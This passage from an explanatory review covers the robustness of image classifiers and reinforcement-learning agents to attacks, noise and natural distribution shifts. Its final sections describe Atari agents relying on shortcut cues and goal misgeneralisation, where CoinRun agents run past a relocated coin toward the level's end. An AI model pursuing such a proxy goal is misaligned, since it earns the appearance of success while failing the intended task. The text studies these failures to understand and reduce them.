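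Training from scratch on all four attacks at once, using the worst attack for each image, did slightly better, at 37.4%, but took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the whole sequence of updates. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy over the four attacks was higher with the updates (58.9%) than with the best method of training from scratch (54.5%), but training from scratch was better on the other two datasets. Continual training is therefore mainly a way to respond quickly to a new attack, and the network remains vulnerable until someone identifies that attack.

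### How much more scale could achieve

Larger networks and more images have produced most of the recent progress, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far this can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted curves to the results. With perfect synthetic images, one of these has the form

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

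where L is a loss that combines errors with and without attacks, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays. Converted into accuracy, the formula levels off at about 90% robust accuracy under the usual cap of 8 levels.

Even getting close to 90% looks impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 chips that were among the fastest at the time. Training their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude, and better methods can reduce the computation needed. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record by about a percentage point with the same amount of computation, by training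 a network less than a third of the size on more images.

Part of the remaining gap is due to the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Based on their answers and those of GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these 727, at least two of the three people saw the same wrong object as the network. If people got all the other attacked images right, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90.5%, close to the limit from the formula.

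The study was small, and the attacks targeted the network, so 90.5% does not measure how people would do against attacks designed for them. The human result still changes the size of the gap. Without the 727 unclear images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and human accuracy is 96.5%, which leaves a gap of 17 points where the picture is still recognisable but the network fails.

The images that fooled both people and the network are consistent with earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which attacks on adversarially trained networks deceived people more often than attacks on ordinary networks. To fool an adversarially trained network, an attacker apparently has to make a horse look more like another animal. This would be unnecessary if the network had only learned to recognise the marks of its training attack.

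## Does exposure to some disturbances prepare a model for natural changes?

Most changes in the images that a deployed classifier receives come from weather, cameras and unfamiliar surroundings, not from an attacker. Developers prepare for them with data augmentation, which means altering training images without changing the correct answer, for example by blurring, rotating or adding noise to them. They cannot imitate every change in advance, so a classifier's robustness to natural changes depends heavily on whether training on a few disturbances also helps with others.

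### Two kinds of noise

Training a network on one kind of noise can fail to prepare it for another kind, even when the two look much alike to people. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports an example with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within a fixed range, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a random share of the pixels pure black or pure white. A network trained on photographs with salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on photographs with uniform noise, and training on uniform noise helped about as little with salt-and-pepper noise.

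The experiment used photographs from ImageNet, sorted into 16 everyday classes such as dog, car and chair, so a random guess is right 6.25% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues showed volunteers each picture for a fifth of a second, then a pattern to cut short further processing in the brain, and asked them to click on a class. They collected 82,880 answers over twelve kinds of distortion, mostly from five or six people per kind. Three standard networks trained only on ordinary photographs matched people on greyscale pictures but did much worse on uniform noise, blur and rotation. Under strong uniform noise, one of them classified almost every picture as a bottle.

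Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion was far better than people at recognizing pictures with that distortion. On other distortions, it was sometimes slightly better than a network trained on ordinary photographs and sometimes worse. Training on a wider variety of distortions did not solve this problem. Two networks trained on everything except one of the two kinds of noise did well on all eight of their training conditions, but got only 11 to 14% right on the noise left out, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

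Nobody measured how well people recognise objects under salt-and-pepper noise, so Geirhos and colleagues relied on an informal impression that it is about as hard as uniform noise. The networks' failure does not depend on this comparison, and it counts against the idea that variety alone produces general resistance. The eight training conditions did not include the noise used in the test, so the coverage bound sets no limit on errors under that noise.

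Geirhos and colleagues leave the cause open. The networks may have learned a trick specific to each type of noise. When salt-and-pepper noise has replaced half the pixels, the other half are still exactly right, so a network can do well by ignoring pure black and pure white pixels. That trick would not work on uniform noise, which alters every pixel.

### When training on noise does carry over

Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reported a much better result in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They trained with Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve, and speckle noise, which is stronger on brighter pixels. They tested on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage such as heavy compression to ImageNet's test photographs. With properly tuned noise, a standard network matched the best earlier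 result, including on corruptions it had not trained on. Performance rose further when they trained the network against whatever distribution of noise it currently handled worst. This is a restricted form of adversarial training, in which the attacker chooses the statistics of the noise but not the value of each pixel.

Part of the explanation may lie in the frequencies that a disturbance affects. Fine detail, where brightness changes from one pixel to the next, makes up an image's high frequencies, and broad shapes make up its low ones. Noise that hits each pixel independently mostly spoils fine detail, because it averages out over larger areas. If the noise has a typical size of 40 brightness levels, for example, averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduces it to

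$$\frac{40}{\sqrt{16}} = 10$$

A network that learns to rely on broad shapes should withstand noise, as well as blur and compression, which mostly remove fine detail. This reasoning does not apply to fog, because fog lightens large areas at once and averaging nearby pixels does not remove it.

But frequency cannot fully explain the results. Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise affect much the same frequencies because both alter pixels independently, yet training on one did not help with the other. The strength of the training noise may also matter. Rusak and colleagues emphasize tuning it, whereas Geirhos and colleagues drew it evenly from a range that extended to replacing 95% of the pixels.

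Results also depend on how closely the training disturbances resemble those in the test. Several of ImageNet-C's corruptions are types of noise, so a network trained on noise has an advantage on part of the test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, cite a finding by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie that augmentations proposed for robustness worked well only because they were similar to ImageNet-C's corruptions. If that is right, a high score partly reflects how well the developers anticipated the test.

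### From artificial to natural changes

Real photographs differ in ways that no simple formula describes, such as where they were taken and what else is in the scene. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) made the largest early comparison of artificial and natural changes. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Of these networks, 86 had some training or design meant to make them robust, and 30 had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains.

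Seven of the conditions were natural shifts, made only of unmodified images. One was ImageNetV2, a new test set collected in the same way as the original. Another, ObjectNet, shows objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles. Others came from video, and one consisted of photographs that a standard network had misclassified.

A network that is better at ordinary photographs is usually better at unfamiliar ones too, so a higher score under a shift does not by itself mean that a robustness method worked. Taori and colleagues therefore measured what they call effective robustness:

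$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of network f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift, and β is the accuracy that ordinary networks with the same acc₁ typically reach under the shift. If ordinary networks that score 80% on the standard test usually score 68% under the shift, a network that scores 80% on the standard test and 70% under the shift has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

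Most of the robustness methods had close to zero effective robustness on the natural shifts. Success on artificial changes was also a poor predictor of success on natural ones. Across the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on image corruptions, and −0.05 with that on adversarial attacks. Some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors, but networks trained on them still did not become much more robust to natural shifts.

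Only training on larger and more diverse data helped with several of the natural changes, and only slightly. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 million images showed no improvement. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, some as small as one thirty-second of the images, which lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. More images from the same source therefore seem to improve accuracy but not effective robustness, at least at this scale.

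Artificial exposure generally failed, with two notable exceptions, both datasets of nearly identical video frames. The test counts the worst frame in each sequence, and adversarially trained networks had an effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on the two datasets. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ by small changes much like those in the networks' training. But these networks were less accurate to begin with. Compared with networks of the same design without adversarial training, their accuracy on the worst frames was on average 8.5 points lower on one dataset and 0.7 points lower on the other, so a developer would not have gained accuracy on these tests by using them.

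The other, more encouraging exception is ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet's classes. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on it and, unlike the adversarially trained networks in the video test, was also 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. A combination of two augmentation methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Classifiers often rely on texture, which drawings simplify or leave out, so exposure that makes a network less dependent on texture may well prepare it for drawings. However, the largest gain on ImageNet-R, 29.1 points, came from extra training data, which may have included drawings.

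### Whether web-trained models had seen the test

The same doubt is stronger for models trained on images from across the web. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with short texts, does far better on sketches and paintings than networks trained on ImageNet. Either its varied training taught it something general, or its training data already included sketches and paintings.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by removing training images that closely resembled test images and training CLIP again. They started with LAION, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and dropped near-duplicates to leave about 200 million. Similarity clearly mattered, as CLIP got about 69% of test sketches right when LAION contained a copy, but 35% when even the closest LAION image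 was quite different.

They then made LAION as dissimilar to the sketch test as ImageNet is:

1. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and noted how similar it was.
2. They removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that.
3. They trained CLIP from scratch on what was left.

This removed 8.3 million images, and accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to get about 14%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain little of CLIP's success, and that CLIP had learned more general features because its training data was large and diverse.

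But removing the closest matches leaves many other drawings. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, the procedure removes similar sketches of dogs but may keep thousands of sketches of cats and chairs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier pruning, or over 11 million, were still renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art.

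This time they removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, used most of them to train a classifier that separates photographs from renditions, and kept only the images it classified with high confidence. This left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the standard test sets in the same way because many mixed the two styles. They trained CLIP on several collections of 57 million images each.

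| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in the training set, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, to about the level expected of a network trained on ImageNet. The ratio was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs would probably not close the gap. The 2024 paper says that it directly challenges the 2023 paper's conclusion, and that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of generalisation.

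The two experiments are easier to reconcile than this suggests. CLIP can recognize sketches of dogs without having trained on any, if it has seen photographs of dogs and sketches of other things, but it does badly if it has seen no sketches at all. This would mean CLIP can recombine what it has learned, as Chang and colleagues' definition of coverage allows, but not when a whole kind of image is missing from its training data. The 2023 paper raises this possibility but doesn't settle it.

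Training on photographs also helped somewhat with renditions. The accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues gradually added renditions in the 2024 experiments, models that had trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Broad exposure therefore reduced but did not eliminate the need for specific exposure later.

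### Distortions made to be new

If web data already contain most kinds of blur and noise, ImageNet-C no longer measures how well a model handles unfamiliar changes. Li and colleagues built LAION-C to replace it, with six distortions so artificial that they should hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other photographs with matching colours, and another redraws it in short, bent vertical lines. On a statistical measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

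They tested 58 vision models, and 19 people in a laboratory, on sorting images into 16 classes. The table compares the best person on each distortion with the model that had the highest average and with a smaller network trained only on ImageNet.

| Distortion | Best person | Best model overall | ImageNet-only network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other photographs | 58.0% | 48.8% | 28.0% |
| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
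| Shifted strips and colours | 78.7% | 70.8% | 20.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 63.4% | 97.2% | 23.4% |
| Covered with geometric shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Covered with small image patches | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| Average | 55.2% | 67.5% | 19.9% |

In 2018, people did much better than networks on unfamiliar distortions. In this test, the best model does much better on average than the best people, so web-trained models cannot be succeeding only because they have seen the test distortions. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 54.1%, about the same as the best people.

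It is harder to say how much of this comes from varied training data. The leading models are also larger than the ImageNet-only network, use larger images and have a different design. Some of them learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this helps them recognize covered objects. That explanation fits only some of the results. BEiT v2, which also learned from partly hidden images, got 43.8% with the image patches but 11.8% with the geometric shapes, not far above chance.

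The models also seem to recognize objects differently from people. They make different mistakes, and some can still name an object when patches hide nearly all of it, probably by using the bits of background between the patches. This shortcut could fail when the background is unusual for the object, such as a boat parked in a driveway.

Direct exposure still made a large difference, even after very broad training. Li and colleagues took a model first trained on two billion web images and trained it further on 336,000 pictures with the six distortions. Its average accuracy on distorted pictures rose from about 57% to about 88%, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. They ran this experiment only to check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information, and they advise against training on LAION-C because it would then no longer test models on anything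 new.

### Help under natural change and harm under attack

The same training data can affect a model's handling of natural shifts and of attacks differently. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, compared several ways of changing the data on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and recognising digits. The first two tasks used language models.

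One of the methods, filtering, is meant to eliminate shortcuts by removing the examples that contain them. It trains simple classifiers on small parts of the data and keeps only the 10% of examples that are hardest for them to classify. The table shows average accuracy for the two language tasks on data from other sources or tests of known weaknesses ("shift"), and on test sentences altered by swapping letters, replacing words and similar changes ("edits").

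| Change to the training data | Sentence pairs, shift | Sentence pairs, edits | Questions, shift | Questions, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 79.7% | 32.9% | 59.5% |
| Data from other sources added | 63.3% | 80.0% | 42.7% | 61.0% |
| Augmented copies added | 63.1% | 80.0% | 32.4% | 60.5% |
| Filtered to the hardest 10% | 65.8% | 64.3% | 21.4% | 47.4% |

On sentence pairs, filtering gave the best result under natural shift and by far the worst on edited sentences. The gain under natural shift came largely from pairs in which one sentence repeats a run of words from the other but is not implied by it. For example, "The lawyer near the judge slept" contains the words "the judge slept" but does not imply that the judge slept. On questions, augmentation helped slightly with edits and hurt slightly under natural shift.

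Gokhale and colleagues conclude that filtering damages adversarial robustness. For sentence pairs, their figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that filtering made the model less accurate in general. Accuracy on the original, unedited test sentences fell from 89.6% to 62.6%. The unfiltered model therefore lost about 10 points when the sentences were edited, and the filtered one lost nothing. In the terms Clarysse and colleagues used for bird photographs, filtering sharply raised ordinary error but not susceptibility. Discarding 90% of the training examples could easily have this effect. The edits are also a mild attack, since most follow fixed rules and are not designed to exploit a particular model's weaknesses.

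Filtering causes problems beyond reducing the amount of data. Gokhale and colleagues compared filtered sets of digits with random samples of the same size, and models trained on the random samples were more accurate on digits from other sources. The easy examples that filtering removes are often typical ones, which a model also needs.

The digit task was also used to compare random and adversarial changes. The networks trained on plain handwritten digits and then had to read coloured digits and house numbers. Their accuracy was 46.0% after ordinary training and 53.2% after training on digits altered to raise the network's loss. It was 68.7% when training passed each digit through a random filter that changes its colours and textures, and required consistent answers. Adversarial training gave the best results of all the methods when the networks were attacked. Each kind of exposure therefore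 helped most with the changes it resembled.

Developers can try to combine the two by searching for natural-looking changes that fool the model. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), using an image generator whose internal settings control different aspects of a scene. In pictures of bedrooms, some settings move the camera, some change the furniture, and some change colours and materials. The training program adjusts a few of these settings at a time until the classifier makes a mistake, then trains the classifier on the resulting picture with the correct label.

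Poursaeed and colleagues report that this method improved accuracy on unaltered images, on images from other sources and under several kinds of attack not used in training, including changes of colour and shape. We would expect this result if varied training images help more than merely adversarial ones. However, the method can only search among images the generator can produce, so a generator trained on tidy bedrooms will not prepare a classifier for messy ones.

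## Do trained agents overfit to one narrow way of winning?

An agent's choices determine what it encounters next, whereas a classifier handles one input at a time. An agent can therefore settle on a way of winning that works only in its training environment, and never encounter the situations that would reveal the weakness.

### Why a fixed environment can favour a fragile policy

Most game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, and the environment responds with a new situation and sometimes a reward, such as points. The training program then makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. Nobody gives the agent the right answer. Training simply raises the average reward, which for a policy π is

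$$J(\pi)=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)$$

where d with the subscript π is the share of its time that the agent spends in situation s, π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a there, and r is the reward. If the agent never reaches a situation, its share is zero, and what the policy would do there has no effect on J. These gaps can grow as the agent improves. A simulated driver that has learned never to skid gets no more practice at recovering from a skid.

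A fragile policy may even earn slightly more reward than a sound one. In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is close to the ball's. Suppose an agent returns 95% of shots by watching the ball and 97% by watching the opponent's paddle, which is larger than the ball. Training will favour watching the paddle, even if the agent would then return only 10% of shots against an opponent that stood still.

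Now let the opponent stand still in a share p of the training games. Watching the ball becomes the better policy when

$$97(1-p)+10p<95$$

which means when p is above about 2.3%. In this example a little of the right variety reverses the choice, while any number of extra ordinary games would leave it as it was.

### Simplified Atari games

Real Pong agents rely on the opponent's paddle. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on altered versions of old Atari video games, made by overwriting values in each game's memory as it ran. In Pong, they froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. The standard agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play.

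An agent trained with PPO, a widely used method that changes the policy in small steps, won the original game by 18 points on average and lost the altered one by 15. Four of the five other standard agents also went from winning to losing. The fifth was trained with IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of the agent playing in parallel, and its lead only fell from 9 points to 6. Developers could easily have missed the problem, because maps of the pixels that mattered most to PPO agents highlight the ball as well as both paddles, which makes it look as if the agents follow the ball.

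To check whether the altered games were simply harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of them. The final data cover 128 people, eight or nine per game. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. The table shows some of the average scores, first for the original game and then for the altered one.

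| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing, own player red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

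To compare changes across games, Blüml and colleagues first subtract what random play would score:

$$\text{change}=\frac{(M'-R')-(M-R)}{|M-R|}$$

M and R are the player's score and the random-play score on the original game, and M′ and R′ are the same scores on the altered game. Random play loses Pong by about 20.6 points in both versions. The change is therefore about −85% for PPO, −10% for IMPALA and +55% for people.

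People improved on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA lost more than half of its score on 10 of them, and the other standard agents generally lost more. But IMPALA still averaged above human level across a larger set of about 30 altered games. "Human level" here means the score of professional game testers on the original game, so the comparison favors the agent when the altered version offers more points. In one version of Asterix, for example, random play scores about 2,060, compared with 220 in the original. The average leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, so a few extreme scores cannot explain it, but IMPALA could still have failed on particular games.

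SCoBots lost the least, about 20% overall. They receive a list of the objects on the screen and their properties, and choose actions with a decision tree, a series of simple tests. Changes of colour barely affected agents that work with objects, but most changes to the rules of play still hurt their performance badly. In Pong, two agents that saw masks marking the objects instead of the raw picture fell only from 18 and 19 points to 12. Both could still see the opponent's paddle, so changing the form of the input was apparently enough to make them learn to rely more on the ball. However, developers have to build knowledge of each game's objects into these agents.

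It is less clear why IMPALA held up better than PPO. Blüml and colleagues suspect that IMPALA's parallel data collection and smoother updates helped, among other things. Network design might also matter, but the paper gives conflicting descriptions of PPO's network.

### What the comparison with people can show

The human results support the claim that most of the altered games are easier, but they exaggerate the contrast with the agents. People always played the altered game last, after the most practice, and could keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' parameters were fixed. People also started from low scores, which left plenty of room to improve. In the altered Pong they still lost by 12 points, only 3 points better than the PPO agent that had supposedly collapsed.

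Some of the agents' failures have causes other than overfitting. In Kangaroo, the player can earn points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit or reaching a baby kangaroo at the top of the screen. A PPO agent trained on the original game scored zero when the monkeys were removed. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) also trained a PPO agent on this safer version from the beginning, for 10 million frames, and it scored zero as well. It apparently never reached a reward, so training had nothing to reinforce.

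Pong and Ms. Pac-Man are clearer cases because PPO can learn the altered versions well when trained on them. In the same experiments, a PPO agent trained on ordinary Pong won it by 16.0 points but lost the altered version by 12.6, while one trained on the altered version won that by 18.1. In Ms. Pac-Man, changing the maze cut the score from 2,312 to 456, but an agent trained on the changed maze scored 2,228. Training only on the original game doesn't reward an agent for learning what the altered version requires.

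### How many levels are enough?

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed the game CoinRun to find out how many versions of a game an agent needs if one is too few. A character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply is practically unlimited.

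Cobbe and colleagues trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on a new random level every time. Each trained for 256 million steps and then played new levels from the same generator. The table shows the share of levels they completed, for a simple network with three convolutional layers and for the deeper network designed for IMPALA.

| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
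|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The simple network overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and still noticeably at 16,000. Both networks did best with unlimited levels, where agents met about 2 million different levels and memorising any one of them was of little use. The deeper network needed far fewer levels, which suggests that its design makes general solutions easier to learn, but with 100 levels it did no better than the simple one.

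The number of training levels required also depends on the task. In a maze game where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those but 68% of new ones. The gap was still 12 points with 16,000 mazes, and closing it took about 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun, with coins scattered over platforms, adding levels beyond a certain point raised the score even on the training levels, from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with unlimited ones. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum in the generated levels, and say that with more levels agents are more likely to learn skills that carry over from one training level to another.

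### Random actions and memorised routes

When levels are scarce, developers can add randomness to the agent's play instead. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and gave each action a fixed chance of being replaced by a random one. This improved results on new levels more than any standard method against overfitting they tried, including penalising large weights and covering parts of the picture with coloured rectangles. The comparison isn't entirely even, because agents trained with random actions learned more slowly and so were trained for twice as many steps as with most of the other methods.

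Random actions probably help because they make memorised routes useless. If a level takes 200 steps and one action in ten is random, the chance that the agent's chosen actions all go through is

$$0.9^{200}\approx 7\times10^{-10}$$

The agent has to cope with wherever the random actions take it, so it practises in many situations that it would otherwise avoid.

This does not prevent agents from relying on a shortcut that still works in those situations. The Atari games used by Blüml and colleagues already included randomness, because they repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The opponent's paddle still followed the ball, and agents kept following the paddle. Random disturbance can therefore fix one form of overfitting in an agent without fixing another.

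### Overfitting to the level generator

CoinRun's new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues also tested agents on human-designed levels and found that agents can overfit to the generator itself (*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, 2018).

In one of their games, a small Zelda-style dungeon game, the player finds a key and leaves through a door. An agent trained on a single hand-made level scored 7.0 out of 8 on that level and at most 0.5 on each of the others. Training on a new generated level each time worked better. After 100 million steps, an agent trained on hard generated levels scored 4.4 out of 6.9 on new ones. But it scored between −0.3 and 2.5 on the five hand-made levels, where the maximum was 8 or 10.

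The generators could produce between about 10⁸ and 10²⁴ different levels per game, depending on the difficulty setting, so a shortage of levels was not the problem. Agents trained on only four of the hand-made dungeon levels scored 1.9 on the fifth, while agents trained for the same number of steps on generated levels scored less than 1. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single test level and four training runs, but it suggests that a few relevant examples can help more than a huge number of less relevant ones.

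The contrast was sharper in Frogs, where a frog crosses roads and rivers. The best agents won 57% of hard generated levels and none of the five hand-made ones. One hand-made level has a river in the row where the frog starts, which the generator never produces. The other four look closer to generated levels, and Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain why the agents failed on them. In a third game, Solarfox, training on generated levels carried over well to hand-made ones. One agent got 63% of the maximum score on hard generated levels and between 45% and 76% on hand-made levels.

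### Letting the agent's results set the difficulty

The successful Frogs agents had trained on levels whose difficulty depended on their own results. Difficulty started at 0 and could rise to 1, and the training program raised it by 0.01 after each win and lowered it by 0.01 after each loss. Under this rule, difficulty climbs as long as the agent wins more than half its games and then levels off, so the agent spends most of its time on levels it wins about half the time.

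This is a simple form of automatic environment design, in which a program chooses or builds training environments based on what is currently difficult for the agent. It helped greatly in Frogs, where agents that trained only on the hardest levels never won. But it hurt performance in Boulderdash, where the player digs for gems under falling rocks. Difficulty stuck at about 0.2 because the agents kept dying early, and they scored 4.9 on the hardest levels, compared with 8.3 for agents that had trained on those levels from the start.

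The program also cannot build anything its generator leaves out. An agent could win every level the Frogs generator can make without ever having practiced with a river in the first row.

### Randomised simulators and hostile opponents

Robots have the same problem on a larger scale, since developers train them in simulators that never match the real world exactly. Domain randomisation varies features of the simulator, such as textures, lighting, weights or friction, from one run to the next. If the policy works across a wide enough range, the real world may look like one more variation. Justesen and colleagues cite a robot arm that could grasp objects in realistic settings after training in randomly varied simulations, and an aircraft that flew indoors after training in a simulator with crude random textures.

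However, the training range has to include the conditions the agent will face. If a walking robot trains on floors with a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.0, nothing in its training rewards a gait that works on ice at 0.1. Widening the range has a drawback when the robot cannot tell which floor it is on, because it then has to use one cautious gait everywhere. Justesen and colleagues think randomisation alone is not enough to move agents from simulation to the real world.

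Developers can also train the agent against an opponent whose reward rises when the agent's reward falls. For the walking robot, the opponent might choose when and where to push. As in adversarial training of classifiers, the agent is trained to handle the worst disturbance the opponent can find, rather than to do well on average across random ones.

Suppose that a fast gait earns 10 points if nobody pushes the robot and nothing if someone does, and that a steady gait always earns 7. If the opponent can push every time, training will choose the steady gait. In the real world, the fast gait would be better unless a push came on more than 30% of walks, because

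$$10(1-p)<7 \quad\text{when}\quad p>0.3$$

Developers can limit how often or how hard the opponent pushes, but to set those limits they need some idea of what the robot will encounter. Training against an opponent that can only push also cannot prepare the robot for slippery floors.

Blüml and colleagues call domain randomisation and training against an opponent "partial defenses", and say that agents trained this way can still fail when an irrelevant cue disappears. This is plausible for Pong. Random colours would stop an agent from relying on the colour of its paddle, and random pushes would make the ball's path harder to predict, but the agent could still use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

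### Entropy bonuses

Another approach is to stop training from discarding alternatives that are nearly as good as the best one. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. An entropy bonus adds this to the reward, so for a single decision training maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)\;-\;\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

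where q(a) is the expected reward of action a and β sets the size of the bonus. In the best policy, the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power q(a)/β.

Suppose an agent can reach a goal by two routes, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. Without a bonus, it always takes the first. With β = 0.1, it takes the first 73% of the time and the second 27%, which lowers its average reward from 1.0 to about 0.97. If someone later blocks the first route, the agent trained without a bonus gets nothing. The agent trained with β = 0.1 still gets about 0.24 on average straight away, and if it can still learn, it already has experience of a route that works. A very small bonus has little effect, since with β = 0.01 the agent takes the first route more than 99.99% of the time.

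In CoinRun, a larger entropy bonus improved agents' performance on new levels about as much as random actions did. Cobbe and colleagues had little success combining either technique with the other methods against overfitting, and they don't know why. They expect less benefit in games that already involve a lot of chance.

The bonus rewards variety in single actions, not in strategies. A Pong agent can vary when it moves and still rely on the opponent's paddle as its cue every time. To preserve a second strategy, developers would have to reward agents for relying on different cues, or train several agents and compare how they behave when a cue disappears.

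The same arithmetic applies when developers train language models with reinforcement learning, where each piece of text the model adds is an action. Suppose one method of solving maths problems earns a reward 95% of the time and another 90%. Training on reward alone favours the first method, and the model may lose the second, even though the second would have solved some of the problems on which the first fails. But a language model starts with a far broader range of behaviours than a new game-playing agent, so the CoinRun results are a poor guide to the size of this effect in language models.

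### "Go right" instead of "get the coin"

The CoinRun agents that did well on new levels may still not have learned what the designers intended. In every level the coin was at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on ordinary levels and then placed the coin at random. The agent dodged enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

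Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but earns little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or dies. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can do much more in pursuit of the wrong goal.

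Their formal definition asks whether the agent's path τ is better explained by some goal than by a policy with no goal. The probability of the path under a mixture of goals is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

where η(R) is the prior probability of goal R. A second mixture does the same for policies that nobody has optimised. Goal misgeneralisation means that reward is low but, on average over the agent's paths, the first probability is higher than the second. For example, suppose that an agent takes ten steps to the right along a corridor, past the coin. A policy that steps left or right at random would do this about once in 1,000 times. If "reach the right end" has a prior probability of one in ten, and an agent with this goal would take that path 90% of the time, the first probability is at least 0.09. So the path looks purposeful, even though it earned nothing.

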